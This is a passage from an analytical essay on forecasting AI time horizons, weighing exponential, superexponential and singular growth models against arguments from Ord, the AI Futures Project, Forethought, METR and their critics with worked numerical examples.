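The theorem is correct if the inequality holds at every level of capability, but data only cover levels that AI has already reached. For example, the double exponential's growth rate initially behaves like H^1.13, very close to the H^1.12 of the constant-ratio curve. After 18 doublings its exponent has fallen to 1.05, and it keeps falling towards 1 without reaching it. An exponent above 1 is some evidence for singular growth, as Ord says, but he argues that no measurement over a finite range can confirm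 or rule out singular growth.

### How long one feedback cycle takes

A self-improving capability grows in rounds. In each round, researchers or AIs build a better system, which then helps build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some fixed positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and if each round adds a finite amount, the capability is still finite on that date.

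He proves that growth in such steps is singular in time exactly when the rounds take a finite total time and the capability grows without limit over infinitely many rounds. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, growth is not singular despite the huge gains, because the rounds take infinitely long in total. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, growth is singular.

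Ord uses a simple example that Ray Solomonoff wrote about in 1985, in which computer speed reaches infinity in a finite time. AI researchers that run on computers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take four years in total. In practice, training a model or building a chip factory takes time that is hard to shrink towards zero, so Ord expects self-improving AI to grow faster than an exponential only while the time between generations is falling, then to settle into a faster exponential, and eventually to level off.

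Shrinking doubling times don't make A reach infinity in a finite time if generation times stay constant. Suppose A starts at 2 and each one-year generation squares it. The first generation contains one doubling, the second two and the third four, so the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 to 3. But each generation still takes a full year, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long, and A never becomes infinite.

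### Infinity in effective compute and infinity in time

Ord's limit on feedback cycles applies to growth over time, while the constant-ratio curve, H(E), gives the horizon as a function of effective compute. To get a date, a forecaster has to combine H(E) with a forecast of effective compute over time, E(t). The horizon then becomes infinite when E(t) reaches E*, if it ever does.

| Growth in log effective compute | Exponential trend | Constant-ratio curve, d = 0.92 |
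| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady at the recent rate | Horizon always finite | Infinite after 69 calendar months |
| Each year brings 20% less growth than the last | Levels off at about 1,900 hours | Levels off at about 14,000 working years |
| Each 12 months of progress takes 20% less calendar time than the last | Infinite after 60 calendar months | Infinite after 43 calendar months |

If effective compute E grows steadily, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite E also reaches it at a finite date. This requires neither research feedback nor ever shorter research rounds, because E only has to reach the finite value E*. For example, if E* is at 69 months of progress, and one model is at 66 months and the next at 70, a single training run passes E*. Ord's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that each round adds a finite amount to the quantity in question. That assumption holds for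 E here, but it fails for H in the round that passes E*.

In the second row, growth in log effective compute fades, for instance because companies run short of money, chips or energy. The first year brings 12 months of progress and each later year brings 20% less than the one before, so the total never exceeds 60 months and E never reaches E*. The result is sensitive to how fast growth fades. If each year brings 15% less, the total is 80 months and the horizon becomes infinite after just over 12 years. If each year brings 25% less, the total is 48 months and the horizon levels off at about ten working years. Whitfill and colleagues find that slower compute growth also causes large delays under an exponential trend, which never reaches infinity at a finite effective compute. In their model, a one-month horizon at 80% success comes seven years later than under a simple extension of past growth.

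In the last row, effective compute itself becomes infinite, after 60 calendar months. On the exponential trend, the horizon is a power of E, so it becomes infinite at the same time. On the constant-ratio curve, the horizon becomes infinite 17 months earlier, when effective compute reaches E*.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models how research feedback could make E explode. Once AI has fully automated AI research, each doubling of software takes a fixed multiple of the time that the last one took:

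2^(p(1/r − 1))

r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles, and p measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If r is above 1, the multiple is below 1 and software would become infinite in finite time. This is the constant-ratio curve with software in place of the horizon and calendar time in place of log effective compute. With Forethought's median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last.

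Forethought does not expect software to become infinite, so its model lowers r at each doubling until r reaches zero at a ceiling. At the median, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. The ceiling lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research, though Forethought calls this range partly guesswork. In the worked example, E* is about 6.2 orders of magnitude above the starting point. If today's AI is the starting point and both figures are roughly right, the horizon would probably become infinite before software reached the ceiling.

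The AI Futures Project's model has both kinds of infinity. Its horizon becomes infinite at a finite effective compute, and some of its simulations also contain a "taste-only singularity", in which capability doubles faster and faster because AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. This happens when AI's judgement improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and it ends when AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Changing the horizon curve to an exponential would remove the infinity in effective compute, but the taste-only singularity could still occur.

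An infinite time horizon does not make effective compute explode either. Ord compares the horizon to a machine's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine's reliability reaches 100%, even though reliability itself is finite. He adds that a time horizon measures duration rather than speed, so an infinite one is unlikely to make research rounds much shorter.

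## The argument that AI better than humans must have an infinite time horizon

The main argument for a time horizon that becomes infinite at a finite effective compute has three premises:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length.
2. Such an AI has an infinite time horizon.
3. Building it takes a finite amount of effective compute.

If all of these are true, the exponential trend has to break, because it gives a finite horizon at every finite effective compute. At some point the horizon must grow faster than the trend.

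Kwa and colleagues argued briefly in 2025 that if an AI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, its X% time horizon is infinite. When METR announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked readers to imagine an AI that reliably does tasks that take professionals 10 years but fails at tasks that take them 160 years. On an exponential trend, that AI would need four more doublings to do the longer tasks. Kokotajlo found it more plausible that AI would at some point jump to tasks of any length. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the same reason for its superexponential default. In a reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project said that the 45% weight it had given to superexponential growth in its earlier model was too low.

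The conclusion is modest, since it would hold whether the horizon grew exponentially to ten years and then jumped to infinity or followed the constant-ratio curve. One of the METR paper's authors broadly agreed with Kokotajlo, but explained that a superexponential forecast would have been too speculative for an academic paper. The data were not enough to determine whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster than the last.

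### What it means to outperform people

Whether an AI that outperforms people has an infinite time horizon depends on how the horizon is defined. METR defines it as the task length, measured by how long people take, at which an AI succeeds at a fixed rate, such as 80%. People's own success rate isn't part of the definition. If an AI succeeds at 60% of thousand-hour tasks and people succeed at 30%, the AI outperforms people, but its 80% horizon is still less than a thousand hours.

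Kokotajlo compares the AI with people instead. He uses the term "t-AGI" for an AI that can do basically everything professionals can do in time t or less, just as well and more cheaply. The horizon is then the task length up to which the AI is the better choice, so an AI that is the better choice at every length has an infinite horizon by definition. He accepts that if the horizon only measures which tasks an AI can do at all, it could grow smoothly for a billion years without becoming infinite.

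The AI Futures Project's own definition combines the two. It keeps the 80% success rate but also requires the AI to finish as quickly as the median coder who does similar work at the AI company, and to use no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power. An AI that is better than people therefore has an infinite time horizon only if its success rate also stays above 80% however long the task is, either because it rises with length or because it falls and then levels off. The AI Futures Project considers both much more likely than a success rate that eventually drops below 80%, though it does not dismiss that possibility.

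### A fixed success rate and a constant chance of failure

A simple model shows what a fixed success rate requires. Suppose an AI makes fatal errors, meaning errors it cannot recover from, at a constant rate of h per hour of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is

p = e^(−ht)

If fatal errors occur at a constant rate of h per hour, the 50% horizon is ln 2/h. At one fatal error per 100 hours, the horizon is about 69 hours. At one per million hours, it is about 693,000 hours, or 347 working years. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but it stays finite as long as the error rate is above zero.

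This model fits the exponential trend well. If the failure rate h falls as a power of effective compute, the horizon rises as a power of it, and both can continue forever. Ord found that a constant rate of failure fits METR's data reasonably well, but real success rates fall more gradually with task length than the model predicts. The model puts the 80% horizon at 0.223/h, about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of four to six times.

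Part of the reason may be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The risk per hour may also fall as tasks get longer, in which case the horizon could still be infinite. Suppose that doubling the task length from one hour to two adds 0.05 to ht, the total risk, and that each further doubling adds half as much as the one before. The additions sum to 0.1, so an AI that never failed at one-hour tasks would succeed about 90% of the time on arbitrarily long tasks. Its 80% horizon would be infinite even though it still made mistakes.

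*Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that human success rates in METR's data also drop considerably on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors who had timed the tasks, and got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. They think this is much too low, partly because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early, and would have expected about eight hours. Either way, people have a finite horizon at a fixed success rate, so an AI that merely matched them at every task length would have one too.

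METR times only successful attempts, which widens the gap between the definitions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion cites Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved after about seven years of work. By METR's rule it would be a seven-year task, although most skilled mathematicians would never have finished it. An AI that succeeded at half of all such tasks would have a finite 50% horizon and would probably be far better at them than any person.

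A critic on LessWrong turns the point about errors into a general objection. Some tasks are long because each step is hard, and others because there are many steps. Greater intelligence helps with hard steps. But if an AI has even a small random chance of an unrecoverable error at each step, its success rate goes to zero as the number of steps grows. The critic adds that the effect of errors depends on how the task is scored. If a programmer has to build a game with a thousand levels and every level must run, one broken level fails the task. If only 80% of the levels must run, a programmer who makes occasional errors can still pass, however many levels there are.

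Checking reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. If each of six independent checks catches 90% of the remaining errors, the error rate falls by a factor of a million and the horizon grows by the same factor. An AI that makes random errors could therefore have a horizon far longer than any human project, but at a fixed success rate that horizon is still finite unless the risk of error per hour falls as tasks get longer or the scoring allows some mistakes.

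Eli Lifland tries to overcome this problem by imagining human coders who work 100 times faster. If each could make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed for one, and could recognise a successful attempt, a 2% chance per attempt would give an overall success rate above 80%. With a million attempts, a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt would be enough for a success rate of about 80%. Lifland takes this as a reason to expect infinite horizons, though he is unsure how the chance per attempt changes with task length.

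If the chance of success per attempt falls as e^(−ht), a hundred attempts lengthen the 80% horizon by a factor of about 19 and a million attempts by a factor of about 60, but the horizon stays finite in both cases. The experiment supports an infinite horizon only if a single coder's chance of success stays above some positive minimum at every task length.

### Two error rates

An AI that makes errors can still be the better choice for tasks of every length if it makes no more errors than people do.

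Kokotajlo has a toy model of this, which a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog restates as two straight lines. One gives a person's performance after working for time t, and the other gives the AI's. The AI's line starts higher, but the person's is steeper, so the lines cross at some t, after which the person does better. As AI improves, its line gets steeper and the crossing point moves to longer tasks. Once the AI's line is at least as steep as the person's, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite.

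The same algebra works with error rates. The version here, including its numbers, is an illustration and does not come from the AI Futures Project. Suppose the AI charges a tenth of what a person charges for the same task, and a customer wants as many successes per dollar as possible. If fatal errors occur at constant rates h_AI and h_human, then on a task of t hours the AI delivers

10 × e^(−(h_AI − h_human)t)

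times as many successes per dollar as the person. While h_AI is higher than h_human, this falls as t grows, and it reaches 1 at

H = a/(h_AI − h_human), with a = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

Here a is the AI's advantage on very short tasks. Kokotajlo's version of the same formula has the AI's head start in the numerator and the difference between the two slopes in the denominator.

The table assumes that people make one fatal error per 1,000 hours. It gives the horizon of the same AI on both definitions.

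| AI's error rate, relative to people | 50% horizon (hours) | Horizon compared with people (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 times | 6.9 | 23 |
| 11 times | 63 | 230 |
| 2 times | 347 | 2,303 |
| 1.1 times | 630 | 23,026 |
| Equal | 693 | Infinite |
| One tenth | 6,931 | Infinite |

The AI improves only modestly between the fourth row and the fifth, with its error rate falling by 9% and its 50% horizon rising by 10%. The other horizon becomes infinite because it depends on the difference between two rates, and that difference has reached zero.

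Chess is a real example. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests measuring chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think per move to beat them. That time would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then shot up to infinity. A direct measure of the quality of play would show no jump at the human level. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog uses chess to argue the opposite, that programs far stronger than any person still cannot solve infinitely long puzzles. Both are right, because the first is comparing programs with people while the second is considering which puzzles a program can solve.

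The objection that random errors never vanish is much weaker here, because the horizon stays finite only if the AI keeps making errors more often than humans do. If the AI's error rate in the table levelled off at 1.5 times the human rate, its horizon compared with people would stop at about 4,600 hours, but at 0.9 times the human rate the horizon would be infinite.

One weakness of the comparison is that its answer depends on which people it uses. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half for their contractors, which corresponds to about 0.46 fatal errors per hour. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon corresponds to about 0.06. Taken literally, the comparison implies that AI already has an infinite horizon relative to those contractors. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, and Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the human figure directly with those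 of AI models. Locating the infinity therefore requires good data on how often motivated, well-qualified people fail at long tasks.

The physicist objects to Kokotajlo's straight lines because performance has no natural unit. One can always choose a scale on which the human line is straight, but that gives no reason for the AI's line to be straight on the same scale. He also notes that AI systems' success tends to rise with the logarithm of the computing power they use on a problem, and then level off. If the AI's performance levels off while the person's keeps rising, the person eventually overtakes it. But he expects people to level off too, and an AI is never overtaken if it stays ahead until both have levelled off and its ceiling is higher.

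In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo says he wants measurements of the slope of AI performance against working time, to see whether it has been improving and how far it is from the human slope. He says the results could change his forecast a lot in either direction. They would also be more direct evidence for this argument than another point on METR's graph.

### How quickly the doublings get easier

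The formula for H also gives a doubling ratio, given an assumption about how the AI's error rate falls. Suppose it starts at 101 times the human rate and falls as a power of effective compute, which on its own would produce the exponential trend. H doubles each time the difference between the AI's rate and the human rate halves. That difference starts at 100 times the human rate, so the AI's rate has to fall from 101 times the human rate to 51, then 26, then 13.5, and so on.

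The error rate is a power of effective compute, so the increase in log effective compute needed for a doubling is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. The first doubling needs ln(101/51) = 0.683 units and the second needs ln(51/26) = 0.674, which is 0.986 times as much. The table sets the first doubling at 5.5 months of progress at the recent rate, as in the earlier examples.

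| Doubling | Horizon afterwards (hours) | AI's error rate afterwards, relative to people | Months of progress | Doubling ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46 | 51 | 5.5 | |
| 2 | 92 | 26 | 5.4 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 184 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 368 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 737 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1,474 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 2,947 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 5,895 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
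| 9 | 11,789 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 23,579 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 1 | 37 in total | Approaches 0.5 |

While the AI's error rate is far above the human rate, subtracting the human rate makes little difference, so the curve is almost exponential. The first four doublings take 21.2 months, compared with 22 on an exponential trend. Close to the human rate, the difference between the two rates shrinks in proportion to the remaining progress. Each doubling then requires half of that remaining progress, so the doubling ratio approaches 0.5.

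So the argument can support a singularity without supporting the constant-ratio curve. In this example the doubling ratio passes through 0.92 around the fifth doubling and keeps falling. A forecaster who measured the first two doublings and assumed their ratio was permanent would place the singularity about 393 months away, when it is actually 37 months away.

A constant ratio of 0.92 would require improvement to slow to a standstill exactly as the AI reached the human level, and nothing about the human error rate explains why it should. By the exponent formula for the constant-ratio curve, the difference between the AI and human error rates would shrink as the 8.3rd power of the remaining progress. Starting from 101 times the human rate, the AI would be down to 1.31 times that rate at the halfway point, after 34 months. Getting from 1.31 to 1 would take another 34 months, compared with about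 two months in the table's version.

Other assumptions about how the error rate falls change the early doublings but usually not the late ones. The doubling ratio approaches 0.5 as long as the AI's error rate is still falling at a steady pace when it crosses the human rate. Changing the price advantage, a, raises or lowers the horizon but doesn't affect when it becomes infinite. A higher starting error rate does delay that point, but less than proportionally. If the AI started at 1,001 times the human rate instead of 101, and the first doubling still took 5.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 55 months instead of 37.

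This reasoning assumes that long tasks are hard because of fatal errors, and that these errors occur at a constant rate. A separate argument is that the doubling ratio could fall earlier if longer tasks mostly use skills the AI already has.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Critics also dispute the premise that a finite amount of effective compute is enough for superintelligence. The LessWrong post that asked whether time horizons are inherently superexponential says that the argument assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires an infinite horizon and the exponential trend never reaches one, the trend might bend upward, or AI might not be on course for superintelligence. The post leans towards the second possibility but allows that AI could change course soon.

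Human brains are some evidence that the premise is true, because they are finite physical systems that can handle longer projects without proportionally more memory per step. In the discussion of METR's paper, one commenter worried that acting coherently over 100 years would take far more memory and computing power than acting coherently over 10. Another replied that this can't be a hard limit, because a person doesn't need ten times as much memory per step for a ten-year project as for a one-year project, but that AI might need a new architecture to get past it.

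But effective compute depends on a fixed reference training method. If today's methods could never match an AI that outperforms people at every length, even with unlimited compute, that AI would have no finite effective compute. Even if developers built it with a new method, the curve H(E) would never reach infinity. The AI Futures Project's definition allows small adaptations that let the reference method use more compute, but not a new kind of AI. The premise is therefore a claim about how far current training methods can go, and the human brain provides much less evidence about that.

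Even someone who accepts every premise of the argument may have no reason to forecast an earlier date for AI milestones. Another commenter in the METR discussion distinguishes two claims. The first is that some known mechanism will make horizons grow faster, which would bring the milestones closer. The second is that AI will someday outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend must curve upward before then. The second claim starts from the assumption that such AI will arrive, so it gives no reason to expect it sooner. Someone who had thought a ten-year horizon on an exponential trend was enough for general AI should even forecast a later date on learning that general AI requires an infinite horizon.

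The AI Futures Project uses the argument to choose a curve and then reads dates off it. This is legitimate if the data determine where the curve bends, which the argument itself does not determine.

### An enormous but finite horizon

A superintelligence might have a finite horizon of a million or a billion years. The physicist on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that any finite system has a finite horizon, and that AI would surpass people long before its horizon became very large. An engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on software does ten years of software work in a lifetime, so the physicist considers an AI with 80% reliability at ten-year tasks already superhuman. He argues that its horizon could keep growing exponentially from there to 100 years, 1,000 years and beyond.

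If the horizon comes from a comparison with people, this objection makes little difference to dates. In the example with two error rates, the horizon passes ten working years less than a month before it becomes infinite. Also, no individual can do a task that takes longer than a career, so if an AI beats people at everything up to that length, its only human competitors on longer tasks are teams and successive generations of workers.

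The objection is stronger at a fixed success rate. The AI Futures Project replies that even an enormous finite horizon may require superexponential growth. A forecaster can estimate when superintelligence will arrive by some other method, such as comparisons with the brain's computing power, then guess the horizon it would have and check whether an exponential trend gets there in time. In the worked example, which starts at one hour, a million working years is about 31 doublings away, or about 14 years at 5.5 months per doubling. If the other method put superintelligence ten years away, the trend would have to speed up. But at 4 months per doubling, a rate the AI Futures Project itself mentions for recent progress, an ordinary exponential needs only a little over ten years. An early enough forecast from the other method can therefore justify faster growth, but a faster exponential would be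 enough, and the reply gives no reason to expect a singularity.

It is also unclear what a horizon of a million years would mean. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most human tasks that take months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks include back-and-forth with a person.

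### A sudden break

The argument also allows growth to stay exponential until somebody finds a way to make AI work well on tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project thinks growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until just before the critical effective compute, but its best guess is that the change will be more gradual and appear earlier. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo asks whether forecasters should instead model new paradigms as a yearly chance of a change in slope.

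A jump to an infinite horizon is the extreme case of such a change. If it has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, it has a 41% chance of happening within five years and a 65% chance within ten, and the median wait is about six and a half years. This model needs no estimate of a doubling ratio, because doublings don't get easier before the jump. It also avoids the problem with effective compute, because a new method can arrive on some date even if today's methods could never match it.

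The two kinds of model differ on whether there would be warning signs. Kokotajlo writes that theory predicts an uptick in horizon growth a year or two before the horizon becomes infinite. The curve with two error rates has such an uptick. Its fifth doubling, which begins 16 months before the horizon becomes infinite, is the first to take at least 15% less progress than the initial one. A sudden break comes with no uptick. Years of steady exponential growth would count against a smooth curve that should already have bent, but would only gradually lower a forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of a break. An initial estimate of 10%, for example, implies a 59% chance of five years without a break, so that outcome would be unsurprising.

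## The argument that longer tasks add less new difficulty

Eli Lifland's second argument for superexponential growth is that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes less new ability than going from 1-minute to 2-minute tasks, because long tasks mostly draw on the same skills. This argument doesn't depend on an infinite horizon. If he is right, doublings could start to get easier long before AI outperforms people at everything.

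### Skills that long tasks share

Someone with months of work ahead usually splits it into subtasks, tries one, and moves on if it works. If it fails, they try again or change the plan. Lifland's argument starts from this loop:

1. Success at long tasks depends mainly on the skills that keep the loop going, such as planning, splitting up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Success at very short tasks depends mainly on specialised knowledge.
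2. These planning and checking skills carry over from one long task to another better than specialised knowledge carries over from one short task to another.
3. AI improves at similar tasks together, so a doubling that depends on shared skills takes less growth in log effective compute.

Lifland describes this argument as an aid to intuition that is less precise than the argument from infinite horizons. He expects the effect to become substantial when tasks take weeks to months, based on his own coding experience.

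Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument in terms of skills. Each skill that people have and AIs lack starts to matter at some task length. Many matter even for short tasks, fewer start to matter at medium lengths, and he guesses that almost none start to matter only for tasks longer than a few years. If AI acquires the missing skills at a constant rate, each doubling of task length takes less progress than the last.

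The effort needed for a doubling is then the number of new skills multiplied by the effort needed to learn each one. If the number of new skills falls by 8% per doubling and the effort per skill stays the same, this gives the constant-ratio curve with d = 0.92. But a commenter on LessWrong objected that the data for learning advanced skills are much scarcer. If the effort per skill rose by 8.7% per doubling, the two effects would cancel and growth would be exponential.

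Each doubling of the horizon can also require less progress than the last without producing a singularity. Suppose the first doubling takes 5.5 months of progress at the recent rate, 4.5 for shared skills and one for new knowledge, and only the shared-skills part shrinks, by 10% per doubling. The second doubling takes 5.05 months, almost the same as on the constant-ratio curve with d = 0.92, and 18 doublings take 56 months, compared with 53 on that curve. But every doubling takes more than a month, so the horizon never becomes infinite at a finite effective compute.

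Kokotajlo derives a singularity from the further assumption that people have only finitely many skills that AIs lack, so AI eventually runs out of skills to acquire. Another commenter replied that skills come in degrees. An AI's planning might improve from 50% of the human level to 60%, and eventually to 200%, without a missing skill ever suddenly appearing.

### Chaining weeks into a year

A simpler version of the argument is that an AI able to do a week's work could do a year's work one week at a time. This depends on whether the AI corrects its mistakes or lets them accumulate.

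Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of week-long tasks, and a year-long project consists of 50 such tasks, each building on the last. An unnoticed mistake in week 3 spoils everything after it. Its chance of completing the project is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. To succeed at 80% of such projects, the AI would have to succeed at 99.6% of the weekly tasks.

Now suppose the AI checks its work at the end of each week and redoes the week if it finds a mistake. If the check catches a fraction c of the bad weeks and never rejects a good one, the chance that a week ends well is 0.8/(1 − 0.2c).

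| Bad weeks that the AI catches | Chance of a successful year | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.001% | 1 week |
| 50% | 0.3% | 1.9 weeks |
| 90% | 29% | 9 weeks |
| 99% | 88% | 89 weeks |
| 99.9% | 99% | 893 weeks (about 18 working years) |

The AI is no better at the work itself in the last row than in the first, so a single shared skill, catching mistakes, can make an enormous difference to long tasks. This supports Lifland's first premise. But that skill doesn't make later doublings take less effective compute. Once the AI catches most of its mistakes, halving the fraction it misses doubles the horizon, whether from 9 weeks to 18 or from 9 years to 18. If the missed fraction falls as a power of effective compute, the horizon grows exponentially. For later doublings to take less effective compute, checking must improve faster than that, or the risk per week must fall as projects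 get longer.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the AI finds its mistakes within a week. If it finds a mistake ten weeks later, it may have to redo ten weeks of work.

### Do the skills carry over for AI?

Employers often use a week-long work trial to choose someone for a job that will last years, because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. A LessWrong writer points out that AIs can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. Similarly, people's scores on short IQ tests correlate with their career success, but an AI's high score is little evidence of its economic usefulness.

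This weakens Lifland's second premise. People who pass a trial can usually remember what they did last month and learn from colleagues, so the employer doesn't need to test for those abilities. An AI may pass without them. But if AIs lack only a few such abilities, acquiring them could lengthen horizons suddenly, as some forecasters expect.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so they leave out working with other people. This could be a new difficulty that starts to matter at the same task lengths where Lifland expects doublings to get easier. Working with others could also make long projects easier, because a colleague may catch mistakes that the AI misses.

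Longer tasks may bring other new difficulties. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's paper, one commenter suggested that as tasks get longer, an AI without enough working memory would have to compress its work into more abstract ideas. People seem to have limits on abstraction, and some computer science students, for example, get stuck at recursion.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, doubts that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length (*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*). He finds it plausible that a project of ten million human-years is harder than ten projects of a million human-years each, because someone has to combine ten very intricate pieces of work. He compares the argument that longer tasks add less new difficulty to a claim that general tactical skill makes later progress in chess easier. If that claim were true, a program should need fewer new skills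 to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500, and he says this has not happened.

Lifland replied that a rating of 3400 is far above any person's and may be close to the limit of how well the game can be played. He thinks going from million-year to ten-million-year tasks is more like going from 2799.99 to 2799.991, with 2800 being roughly the best human level. Someone who can make steady progress on a problem for a million years already has the skills to continue for ten million.

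That is a good answer if the extra years bring more work of the same kind, but Hilton argues that they may bring a new kind. Neither Hilton nor the other side has data on tasks nearly that long.

### titotal's objections to the original case

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a shorter version of this argument with the *AI 2027* model. They wrote that for people, the difference in difficulty between one-month and two-month tasks seems smaller than between one-day and two-day tasks. They also estimated that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. They were unsure whether this applied to AIs, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

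As titotal points out, each of the larger jumps contains about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about 0.53, so the estimate fits each doubling being 10% easier than the last. titotal also calculates that the step from one month to two would have to be 60% easier than the step from one day to two. The correct figure is 40%, because a month is about 4.9 doublings longer than a day and 0.9^4.9 is about 0.6, so the later step would be about 60% as hard.

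titotal doubts the claim even for people. An amateur might get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. Language models need huge amounts of training data, and there are far fewer examples of long tasks than of short ones. titotal wanted Lifland and Jurkovic to find an actual measure of difficulty and show that it falls by 10% per doubling.

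The AI Futures Project agreed that its thinking had been underdeveloped, and Lifland responded with the fuller argument about planning and checking. This argument answers the point about scarce examples only if AI can learn those skills on short tasks and then use them on long ones. Otherwise, developers need examples of year-long work, which are scarce. Lifland still has no measure of difficulty and relies on his own sense of how hard coding projects of different lengths are.

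The original text also argued from release dates. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training finished, while Grok 3 took about a month. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that correcting for this shrinking delay would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal showed that the correction could do the opposite, because if GPT-4 was older than its release date suggests, the progress since then took longer than it seems. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

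### If every step must succeed

Models of why AIs fail at long tasks give a more precise way to ask whether doublings get cheaper. In Toby Ord's model, a task is a series of small steps with a constant risk of fatal error. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, allows the risk to vary. If pᵢ is the chance of doing step i well enough after doing all the earlier steps well enough, the chance of success is

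p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = e^(−S), where S is the sum of −ln pᵢ over all the steps

Ududec, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that S grows roughly as a power of task length. For a task of t hours, this gives

p = e^(−At^α)

When α is 1, this is Ord's model. When α is below 1, each extra hour adds less risk than the hour before. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve of this form to METR's data and found an exponent below 1 for every AI, which convinced Ord that the risk per hour falls as tasks get longer.

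The formula also explains why 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, which Ududec found puzzling. The 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/α) times the 80% horizon, so the ratio is constant as long as α is. The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured corresponds to an α between about 0.63 and 0.82.

In a comment on *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, the post's author suggests that longer tasks might be easier than their length implies because they may contain more repetition and offer more alternative routes to the goal. Every task may also have some difficulty that doesn't depend on its length, in which case the average risk of failure per hour would fall with length even if each extra hour were as risky as the last.

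An α below 1 doesn't make each doubling of the horizon take a smaller increase in log effective compute than the last. The 50% horizon is (ln 2/A)^(1/α). If A falls as a power of effective compute, each halving of A takes the same increase in log effective compute and multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/α). At α = 0.7, that factor is 2.7, compared with 2 at α = 1, so the horizon grows faster but still exponentially in log effective compute.

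If α itself falls as AI improves, each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last. A falling α would fit Lifland's argument, since better planning and checking should stop risks from building up over a long project. Suppose A stays at 0.05, so the AI fails about 5% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 14 hours when α is 1, 192 hours when α is 0.5, and about 18 working years when α is 0.25. If α falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of effective compute, it reaches zero at a finite effective compute and the horizon becomes infinite. If α instead falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling, it never reaches zero, and the horizon grows double-exponentially but stays finite.

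### If the hardest step decides

Hilton's model in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* makes success depend on the hardest step. Longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. A task draws n_T random numbers, which represent the difficulties of its steps, and an AI draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if it has the highest number. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so

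p = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to task length, this is METR's logistic curve with a slope, β, of 1. Hilton ran METR's code for 14 models and got slopes between 0.71 and 1.13. He would expect slopes slightly below 1 because noise in the human times flattens the curve.

METR's human contractors had a slope of 0.56, so their success fell more gradually with task length than any AI's. This would follow from Lifland's argument if people have long-task skills that AIs lack. But the AIs' slopes weren't getting closer to the human one. GPT-2's was 0.71, the original GPT-4's was 0.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.01.

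An AI has to double n_M to double its horizon in this model. If n_M is proportional to effective compute, each doubling takes 0.30 orders of magnitude of compute, and growth is exponential. Hilton cites research on the board game Hex in which an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of games, which matches the formula's result when n_M is twice n_T.

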